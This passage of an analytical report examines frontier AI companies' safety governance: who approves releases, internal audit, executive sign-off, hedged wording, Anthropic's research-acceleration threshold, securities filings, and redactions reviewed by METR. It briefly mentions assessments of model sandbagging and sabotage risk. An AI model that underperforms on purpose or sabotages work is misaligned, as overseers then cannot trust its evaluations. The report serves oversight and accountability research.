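A reader should also check that the offices named in a framework still existed on the release date. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Decision rights may also change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

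Anthropic's procedure is the most detailed of the six. Under version 3.4 of its policy, which Anthropic still listed as current in early December 2026, a risk report goes through these steps:

1. The company's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report with the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to any plans for development or release that depend on it.
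4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects a majority of the board.

The board and the trust must explicitly approve the report if an argument about marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. This safeguard is sensible because a company that points to its rivals' models has an interest in the conclusion. But Anthropic doesn't define "major", and it leaves judgement calls about interpreting the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer is one of the two people whose decision would need the extra approval, and can avoid it by judging the argument minor. The policy also has no rule for when the officer and the chief executive disagree about a report.

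The trust can itself ask for an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, it had not asked for a review of the August 2026 report, and he would like it to do so next time.

GovAI notes that Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy, in 2023, to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy doesn't name the officer, but Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, would take the post. The officer interprets the policy, approves releases under it, and receives reports that the company has broken it, which is a lot of authority for one person. These roles can conflict, and Anthropic partly addresses this by giving staff at least one other executive to report to, who does not answer to the officer. If a complaint is about the officer, staff must be able to report it to a board member.

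Google DeepMind leaves the decision to a governance function without tying it to one office. The February 2025 version of its framework listed three councils, joined by "and/or", as examples of bodies that might approve a response plan. A reader could not tell from that list which council made the final decision on a given model.

Microsoft, Meta and xAI each published a framework in 2025, and a reader checking a later release should look for a newer version first. Microsoft's is fairly clear about who decides. The executive officers responsible for AI governance "or their delegates" make the final decision after staff send them a recommendation, which must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh what remains. Meta describes a review by experts and company leaders from several disciplines, but not which leader decides. xAI planned to give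 each major risk, such as cyberattacks, an "owner" responsible for reducing it, but did not say the owner could stop a release.

| Framework | Drafts or advises | Accepts the risk | Oversees or can block | Unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Board and its Safety and Security Committee | Who decided on a given model, if the chief executive delegated |
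| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Subject experts, with comments from other staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval is necessary if marginal risk plays a major role | What happens if the two approvers disagree, and what counts as "major" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Staff who assess the model | A governance function | No single body identified | Which office decides on a given model |
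| Microsoft, 2025 | Staff who prepare the recommendation | Executive officers for AI governance or their delegates | Board and internal audit | Names of the officers and delegates |
| Meta, 2025 | Experts from several disciplines | Company leaders | Unstated | Which leader decides |
| xAI, 2025 | Risk owners | Unstated | Unstated | Who can approve or stop a release |

The gaps are common across the industry. Stelling and colleagues examined twelve frameworks and found that in most of them it was unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. They also scored most companies poorly on independent oversight.

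### What the published reports record

A framework only describes how a company intends to decide. To learn what happened with a particular model, a reader must consult the documents published with it, which tend to give the outcome and the procedure but no record of the decision itself.

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini says that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached the High threshold. The group only advises on releases, so the card names the adviser but not the person who accepted the advice. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement about Astra is vaguer. It says, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". The statement has a date and a reason, but "we" could mean the advisory group, the leadership or both.

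Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 partly identifies who accepted the remaining risk. One team compiled a report on the models' capabilities, a second team criticised it, and both documents went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who determine the safeguard level. A reader therefore knows which two offices to question. But the card describes this as the company's usual process, attributes the conclusion to "we", and gives no separate account of what the officer and the chief executive thought of the criticism.

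Since then, Anthropic has promised to explain more. When a risk report covers an earlier decision to use a model internally, it must discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the review before internal use. Readers should look in such a section for what the reviewers decided about each model, since a description of the review process would be the same whether they approved the model easily or after a long argument.

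In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind names its Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews safety results and "informs release decisions". The report is even less informative than the OpenAI card, because it describes the council's usual role and not its conclusions about Gemini 2.5. The word "informs" also implies that someone else makes the decision.

Companies may well keep fuller records internally. A chief executive's approval could be in an email or meeting minutes, but outsiders can't tell an unpublished record from one that doesn't exist. Samadi suggests asking for the particular documents behind a claim: the capability report, the safeguards report, the assessment of residual risk and the approval. When a journalist or an official asks for these by name, it is harder for the company to respond with only a general statement about its commitment to safety.

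AI companies sometimes put names to safety decisions. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. His essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), argues that the industry needs to slow down enough to develop AI safely. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal for shared safety standards. Readers therefore know who announced Anthropic's pause, when and why, but the three release documents above don't provide the same information about a decision to go ahead.

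Outside reviewers also sign their work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives the reviewers' names, the date and the terms on which they worked, including Anthropic's right to veto publication. The reviewers examined the argument but had no comparable power over Anthropic's models, so their names do not identify who accepted the risk.

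### Internal audit

Even if the record of a decision is confidential, someone with access could check that it exists. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving this job to internal auditors, who work inside the organisation or under contract to it but report directly to the board. Internal audit dates from the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies, banks and public bodies.

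That reporting line is the main difference between an internal auditor and a safety team that reviews its own work. A safety team designs the tests, runs them and writes up the results for the executives who want to release the model. If it later reviews the process, it is judging its own choices, and its managers may not welcome bad news. An internal auditor should have had no part in the work. The auditor also checks whether the company's way of assessing danger and making decisions is reliable, whereas the safety team assesses whether the model is dangerous.

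Gomez and colleagues divide possible audits into three levels. Model-level audits check, for example, whether dangerous-capability tests reflect how the model actually behaves. System-level audits cover the model's surroundings, such as access controls and monitoring. Governance-level audits examine who has the right to decide, how staff raise concerns, what has to happen before a release and who can override the rules. Of the three, the governance level is the one that concerns who is responsible. An auditor could request the approvals for the last five releases and check whether the right person signed each one before launch, with the advisers' objections attached.

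Governance audits are also the cheapest of the three and go out of date most slowly, because a company changes its committees less often than its models. Model-level audits need scarce experts and can delay a release, and new ways of getting past safeguards soon make their findings obsolete. But Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so about three would be released between annual audits. They therefore also discuss quarterly, rapid and continuous audits, which cost more and interrupt staff more often.

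A chief audit executive would propose the plan, and the board would approve it. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which the executive is an employee who can bring in outside specialists. Employees can see secret technical material with less risk of a leak, but they depend more on the company than outsiders do. The auditors would need documents, interviews with staff and sometimes the test logs.

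Companies that have signed the EU code of practice must already do part of this. They must assign responsibility for checking that their risk management is adequate and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but the code doesn't require them to set up an internal audit department.

Internal audit is less useful to outside readers because the board receives the findings and the public usually doesn't. It may also work poorly in a company whose founders dominate the board. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine safety decision-making too, with access to governance records and interviews with staff. They argue that experience in other industries gives outsiders good reason to distrust companies that assess themselves. The two proposals fit together fairly well, since an outside auditor with a few weeks on site could start from the internal auditor's files.

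### Signatures in finance

Financial regulation goes further by making named people answer for what their companies tell outsiders. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign each quarterly and annual report, certifying that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if they do so wilfully.

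The chief executives of Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, already sign such certificates for their companies' financial accounts. SB 53 does not require any executive to sign the transparency report, and its penalties fall on the company.

The evidence that signatures changed behaviour is mixed. In 2002, US regulators ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to certify their recent accounts under oath. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues found no noticeable market reaction in *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (2007). Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied only banks and found that their share prices rose slightly, especially at banks whose business was harder for outsiders to understand. Signatures may therefore be more informative when readers can't check the contents themselves, as is usually the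 case with system cards.

In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the act. But companies also did more to make their profits look better through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending at the end of the year, which are harder to call false. The act introduced many other rules at the same time, so the study can't isolate the effect of the signatures. It does suggest that if an executive had to sign only for public AI releases, a company might move more of its risky activity into internal use.

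The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and later expanded to most of the financial sector, makes named people responsible for areas of work rather than for documents. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map showing how those responsibilities fit together. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager in charge of that area, but only if it shows that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

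A case from the bank TSB resembles a model release. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that wasn't ready, and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023, a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not making sure that TSB got enough assurance from its main supplier that the supplier was ready. The regulator had to show that he hadn't checked enough before relying on someone else's word, but not that he wanted the system to fail or knew that it would. A regulator could apply the same test to a chief executive who relies on a safety team's summary when releasing a model.

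In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, the great majority of firms said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, since the firms were reporting on themselves to their regulator. Fines on individuals have been rare, and in 2025 the government proposed halving the burden on firms. The regime has probably been more successful at making firms write down who is in charge of what, a record that most of the AI frameworks still lack.

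### Arguments over naming individuals

Naming a person can give a company someone to blame. A chief executive who wants a quick release could have a safety officer sign for it, then dismiss the officer if it goes badly. The fraud at HealthSouth, an American hospital company, shows that this worry is reasonable. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but a jury acquitted its chief executive, Richard Scrushy, the first to be tried under Sarbanes-Oxley. The best protection is to name whoever had the power to say no and to record the advice that person received. Anthropic requires its chief executive and safety officer to approve a risk report together, which makes it harder to leave the officer with all the blame.

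People who fear punishment may also write more cautiously. Anthropic has volunteered many doubts about its own arguments, which a lawyer protecting a named executive might delete. The effect would depend largely on what the law punishes. If executives could be fired or fined whenever a forecast proved wrong, they would have good reason to forecast as little as possible. If they were liable only for failing to take reasonable steps, a written record of doubts and how they dealt with them would be useful evidence in their defence. They would still have some reason to leave doubts out, because the same record could show that they knew about a problem and went ahead.

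Harassment is a more serious risk for junior staff than for executives. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after a threat against employees, and a researcher named on a bioweapons assessment has no security team. But accountability doesn't require naming the researcher, who didn't accept the remaining risk. The people who did are mostly public figures already. A company can publish the position of the person who accepted the risk and give the name to the board or a regulator, who can question that person in private.

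Looking for a single owner can also be misleading when a group really did decide together. Bovens writes that a forum can hold responsible the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member equally, or each member according to what he or she did. The last is the fairest but takes the most investigation. After the financial crisis, the British parliamentary commission whose work led to the Senior Managers Regime complained that top bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Under the regime, managers who share a responsibility are each accountable for all of it. An AI company whose committee approves a release could publish the committee's membership, the vote and the reasons of anyone who disagreed.

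## Reading the wording for uncertainty that has been lost

A committee may approve a release after a split vote and two pages of objections, while the public reads only that the model does not reach a threshold. This can happen without anyone lying, because doubts get lost as a judgement passes from the people who ran the tests to the people who write the announcement.

### How doubts drop out

In a hypothetical example, an engineer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model has passed a threshold. Her team summarizes this as "probably below". The safety committee has one procedure for models above the threshold and another for models below it, so it records "below threshold". Customers then read in the system card that the model does not reach the threshold. Each step is a fair summary of the one before, but a customer might now put the chance that the model has passed the threshold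 at 1 percent.

James March and Herbert Simon called this process uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958). People draw an inference from a body of evidence, then pass on the inference without the evidence. The recipient can't easily check the inference and has to rely on the sender. Thresholds make the problem worse, because a model that is 51 percent likely to be below the threshold gets the same label as one that is 99 percent likely to be.

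Publicity can remove more of a paper's stated uncertainty. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases about health research from British universities with the journal papers behind them. A third of the releases made stronger claims about cause and effect than the papers did. Of the news stories based on those releases, 81 percent also exaggerated cause and effect, compared with 18 percent of the stories based on the other releases.

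Alarming findings can also lose their qualifiers in news coverage. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff involved thought it likely that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. The summary left out "most", "likely" and "well-specified tasks".

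### Six kinds of wording to check

The table lists wording that can hide how uncertain a company is, or how little it has promised.

| Wording | Example | Question for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary verbs | Google DeepMind "aims" to inform governments about some dangerous models, and its assessment of residual risk may consider how bad misuse would be | Could the company skip this and still keep its word? |
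| Undefined degrees | Anthropic rated a risk "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August | What number or event would change the word? |
| Comparison with rivals | Meta's 2025 thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack | Would the answer change if a competitor released a model tomorrow? |
| "No evidence of" | Anthropic reported "little evidence of sandbagging" in Claude Opus 4 | If the problem existed, how likely was the company to find it? |
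| An estimate reported as a limit | Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | What was the best estimate, and how far off could it be? |
| A redefined threshold | OpenAI's "High" was a score after safeguards until April 2025 and has been a level of capability since | Did the word mean the same thing in the previous report? |

In 1997, internet engineers agreed that in their technical standards "must" would mark a requirement, "should" would allow exceptions for good reasons, and "may" would mark something optional. A reader can sort the sentences of a safety framework in the same way. The phrase "as appropriate", which appears in the Seoul commitments, needs particular care. "We will notify the authorities as appropriate" works more like a "may" than the "must" it resembles, because the company decides what is appropriate.

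Undefined terms of degree can mislead even the people who choose them. In 1951, American intelligence analysts described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the office responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. A term can also be used in two senses in the same sentence. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its models "do not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly" to later catastrophes. Here "significant" refers to probability, and "significantly" refers to how much an action would matter. A reader needs a figure, or at least an example, for each sense.

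Comparing a model with its rivals can shift the question from how dangerous it is to how far ahead it is. If two companies' models could both help with the same attack, neither "uniquely" enables it. In its 2025 card for gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, OpenAI asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It concluded that the release wouldn't, because existing open models came close to matching gpt-oss-120b on most tests. This conclusion covers only marginal risk, meaning the risk the release adds to that from existing models.

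The weight of the phrase "no evidence of" depends on how hard someone looked, and where. If testers make 50 attempts to provoke a failure and see none, the true failure rate could still be almost 6 percent. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it could draw some reassurance from the lack of public reports of Claude Opus 4.6 automating a key field, because the public had been using the model for months. The same lack of reports about a model that only Anthropic's staff could use would offer very little reassurance. Monitoring can also have gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the gap in the company's chemical and biological filters lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it. During those months, a lack of alerts from the affected traffic did not indicate a lack of misuse.

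"At least", "up to" and "less than" turn an estimate into a limit. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the autumn system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up in research at 1.5 times or more. A reader who combined that with "not yet by a factor of 2" from August might settle on about 1.75, but Anthropic's own estimate in August was higher.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

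Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI progress that AI itself has dramatically accelerated. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises the two conditions in the version in force since July 2026. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

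In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. A careful reader would therefore have known that Anthropic's confidence had fallen, but not that its estimate was almost at a factor of 2.

METR read a private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in that version was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

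The public sentence fairly reported which side of the line Anthropic thought it was on, but it left out how close the line was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's central estimate was 1.95 but that it thought 1.8 more likely after allowing for overestimation. If its uncertainty followed a bell curve around 1.8, the chance that it had already passed 2 would be about 25 percent with a standard deviation of 0.3, and about 34 percent with a standard deviation of 0.5. "Not yet" would be the more likely answer in both cases, but few readers would guess from those words that the chance of being wrong was so high.

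Anthropic could have stated the doubt by adding one sentence: "Our best estimate is just under 2 and may be too high, but we could plausibly have passed 2 already."

The threshold covers progress that Anthropic observes or expects, but "not yet" describes only the present. The estimate was just below 2 and rising, so a reader would want to know what Anthropic predicted for the next few months.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) presents the claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, while the threshold compares today's progress with an earlier rate. The two comparisons can give different answers. For example, if more staff and computing power had raised progress to 1.2 times the old rate, and AI then multiplied it by 1.7, progress would be 2.04 times the old rate. Anthropic could then say truthfully that AI had not doubled the speed of its research,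 even though progress had more than doubled. Whether that would meet the threshold depends on how much of the increase has to come from AI.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold at the time. It also found that the August report understated the acceleration. Risk can be low even after the threshold is crossed because METR describes it as an early-warning threshold, which is supposed to be reached before the danger arrives. A company that waits until it is sure it has crossed the threshold loses some of the time the warning was meant to provide.

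Cotra went further and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and by then its Responsible Scaling Officer, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". That doubt is close to the one in the private report, and including it would have improved the August sentence.

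### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to go public that autumn, so it also had to describe its risks in a registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At the start of November, it amended the statement to warn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Anthropic was referring to future models and said its current ones had not crossed the threshold. The warning was easy to miss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) lists the new safety text after the quarter's revenue, operating loss and $895.4 billion of computing commitments.

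Anthropic announced in another amendment on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public risk report | Not met, with less confidence than before |
| August | Private version of the same report | Central estimate just below 2, with more than 2 "plausible" |
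| Early November | Amended securities filing | May be met "imminently" |
| 5 November | METR's review | Plausibly crossed by the models of 15 July |
| 10 November | Amended securities filing | Met, on the basis of expectations |

Anthropic's positions in August and on 10 November don't contradict each other. The first concerned what the company had observed, and the second used the other half of the definition. Still, the public needed nearly three months and several documents to learn that both halves mattered. METR's judgement still differs from Anthropic's, because METR thinks the July models themselves may have been enough.

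### What legal liability does to candour

A securities filing carries more legal risk than a safety report. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading registration statement without proving intent to deceive. The chief executive, the finance chief and a majority of the directors must sign the statement. Investors can sue them personally, though they have a defence if they investigated the facts reasonably. The legal protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. California bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only its Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

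The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that the SEC has not ruled on the "accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, so investors have to rely on the threat of lawsuits to deter the company from misleading them.

That fear can make a company admit more. Facebook had warned investors that other parties might misuse its users' data. Shareholders sued, arguing that Facebook already knew the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court let part of the case proceed, reasoning that it can be misleading to call a risk hypothetical after it has happened. A lawyer who knew that case would be nervous about "may imminently meet" after METR published its finding that Anthropic had plausibly met the threshold in July. This may help explain the change five days later, though Anthropic could also have finished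 its own analysis.

Fear of lawsuits can also make the wording vaguer, because an estimate of 10 percent may look foolish in court and "could" is almost impossible to disprove. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes a filing of roughly 300 pages, about 94 of them on risks. In it, Anthropic warned that its technology "could" pose existential risks to humanity and that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline". Nolan also reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has personally put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. An investor would learn much more from that range than from "could", even if the range is only one person's guess.

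Nolan considers these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures from any company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" and mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. They disagree partly about what to compare the filing with, since it is extraordinary next to other companies' prospectuses but muted next to Anthropic's own safety reports. When Mowshowitz reviewed the August risk report, he praised the company for revealing alarming information it didn't have to disclose.

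Research on ordinary companies supports both effects. John Campbell and colleagues (2014) studied the risk sections that the SEC has required in annual reports since 2005. Riskier companies listed more risks and gave more space to the kinds they faced, so the sections were not pure boilerplate. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard (2016) found that while these disclosures were voluntary, companies more likely to be sued listed more risks, updated their wording more often and wrote more readably. The others largely caught up once disclosure became compulsory.

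Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu (2021) found that courts and regulators were less likely to criticise risk sections that were longer and contained more boilerplate. A company that wants to avoid criticism therefore has reason to write long, general ones. Investors learn less from such text. Ole-Kristian Hope and colleagues (2016) measured how specific each company's risk section was by counting details such as names, dates and amounts. When the sections were more specific, share prices reacted more strongly and analysts were better able to assess the companies' risks.

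Together, these studies suggest that liability gets companies to mention more risks but does less to get them to say how large each one is. AI companies may well respond the same way to the new state laws. A reader could test this by counting the numbers, dates and named tests in a company's risk reports from before and after the laws took effect.

### Comparing two versions of a framework

Weakened promises are hard to notice in a new framework because the reader sees only what remains. The old text is needed too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a good place to find earlier wording, since it quotes the policies of twelve companies subject by subject. The comparison then takes four steps:

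1. Run both texts through software that marks the differences, and read the deletions first.
2. For each deleted promise, search the new version and the company's other policies to see whether it has moved.
3. Check the definitions of important words that appear in both versions.
4. Compare the results with the company's own list of changes.

The change from the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (December 2023) to the second (15 April 2025) shows what reading for lost uncertainty can uncover.

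| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | One of four fields with risk levels | No longer a tracked field | A limit on release disappears |
| Condition for release | A score of "medium" or below after safeguards | For High models, safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk | Judgement replaces a written level |
| Rivals' releases | No exception | OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements | A new exception |

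The first row shows a clearly weakened promise. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored above "medium" on persuasion after safeguards, but it dropped this limit in April 2025. The limit had some practical importance because persuasion was the only area in which GPT-4o scored "medium" rather than "low".

OpenAI announced this change and said it would deal with persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. It also said that the framework should concentrate on severe harms that meet five criteria, including that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. This is a reasonable division, since an election campaign unfolds over months and a company can respond during it. But the other policies set no level of persuasive ability at which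 OpenAI must hold back a model, and the Safety Advisory Group would no longer review the subject under the framework. Manipulation returned in May 2026 as a risk in OpenAI's separate governance framework, which is why the second step includes a company's other policies.

The second row is harder to judge. The old framework described "medium" for each field, so an outsider could argue about whether a model fitted the description. "Sufficiently" is more flexible and might lead to stronger protection in some cases, but nobody outside OpenAI can say in advance what it requires.

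The fourth step can uncover changes that the company didn't mention. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out in April 2025 that OpenAI had dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models without including this in its list of changes. He was otherwise pleased that OpenAI had updated the framework.

A threshold can also change while keeping a similar purpose. In May 2025, Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration was two years' worth of progress in one year, compared with the average rate from 2018 to 2024. Progress was measured by "effective" training compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. The July 2026 version measures progress in overall capabilities and compares it with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. A fastest rate can't be lower than the average for the same period, so the new baseline probably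 makes the threshold harder to reach. The change of measure could make it harder or easier. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for both changes, but a reader can't treat "not met" in 2025 and "not met" in 2026 as results of the same test.

Differences between companies cause a similar problem. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies' thresholds vary so much that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one. It proposes common thresholds, with those for misuse based on the harm a model would be expected to cause.

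Few readers make this kind of comparison, even when money is at stake. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared successive annual and quarterly reports from American companies. Companies that changed their wording the most tended to have lower share returns over the following months, and changes to the risk sections were especially informative. Share prices hardly moved when the reports came out, which suggests that most investors had not noticed the changes. AI safety frameworks have fewer readers with a financial reason to check for such changes.

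### When a hedge is the accurate choice

Careful wording is not always evasive. A company that can't tell whether a risk is one in 100 or one in 10,000 would overstate its knowledge by giving a precise figure. "May" is also the right word for an option the company wants to keep open. Anthropic could defend its August sentence on similar grounds, because the private report leaned towards a figure below 2, and METR agreed that the risk was low.

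Numbers can mislead too. METR's 1.97 came from a single indicator, and when METR separately assessed October's progress, it said it would not have been surprised by a rate as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Publishing 1.97 alone would have suggested too much precision. In informal polls that Brinsa describes, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That figure measures how productive people felt, but a headline could easily present it as the speed of AI progress.

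A numerical range avoids much of this difficulty, and it works best next to the word it explains. The UN's climate panel defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90 percent. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) found that people who read the panel's sentences often took the phrase to mean a much lower probability, even with the definitions available. Their understanding improved when the range appeared in the sentence itself.

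Companies may worry that admitting uncertainty will cause people to trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range reduced people's trust in a figure and its source only slightly, while a verbal warning that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more. The experiments covered topics such as unemployment and migration, so readers might react differently when a company describes the dangers of its own product.

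## Judging redactions and the outside reviews that stand in for them

Readers can closely examine only what a company publishes. Companies remove figures, passages and whole analyses from their disclosures, and some let outsiders read the full version and report on it. Readers then have to judge whether the cuts are reasonable and how far to trust those outsiders.

### Why companies withhold evidence

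Company policies usually justify redactions by citing some mix of misuse, security, trade secrets and privacy. A dangerous detail could help someone misuse a model, and a description of the company's defences could help an intruder. Rivals could copy training methods, and employees may have answered a survey in confidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two of these reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work: some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

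Companies also redact to avoid embarrassment, but they don't list that reason in their policies. A reader can look for it by comparing what was removed with the smallest cut that would serve the stated reason. The risk of misuse may justify removing the name of a pathogen from a test question, but it seldom justifies removing the score. Privacy justifies removing an employee's name from a survey, but not the number of employees who thought the model was dangerous. If a company has cut much more than its stated reason requires, embarrassment becomes a more plausible explanation, though a nervous lawyer or a tight deadline can also lead to excessive cuts.

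Some redactions serve more than one purpose. A company that thinks AI is advancing too fast has a safety reason to keep its research methods from rivals, since publishing them could speed the rivals up. It also has a commercial reason. Outsiders can't tell which reason weighed more, and the company's own staff might disagree.

### What a reader can infer from a gap

The form of a cut matters as much as the reason for it.

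| Form | What the reader sees | What the reader can still infer |
|---|---|---|
| Marked and explained | A gap, with the subject and the reason | Which claims have lost support, and whether the reason fits the cut |
| Marked only | A gap | Where the missing text was and, from the sentences around it, its probable subject |
| Summarised | The company's account of evidence it has not published | What the company says it found, but not whether the account is accurate or complete |
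| Silent | A text that looks complete | Nothing, unless another version or an outside reviewer reveals the gap |

METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 is a good example of explained redactions. When a reader asked about them, METR's Lucas Sato listed what was missing: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. He added that none of the missing material had affected METR's conclusions. Readers who trust METR can therefore stop worrying about most of the gaps.

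An outside reviewer can also check a company's redactions directly. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its 2025 sabotage report, and METR judged that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. For the later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed a version that included five passages missing from the public text.

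Summaries are easier to overlook than redactions because they leave no visible gap. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey of 16 employees. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. The survey summary also counted a missing answer as a no, a mistake that only someone with the individual answers could have caught.

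A report with no visible redactions may therefore leave out more information than a heavily redacted one. Readers should check whether the report gives evidence for each important claim, as well as looking for redactions.

### METR's redaction statement

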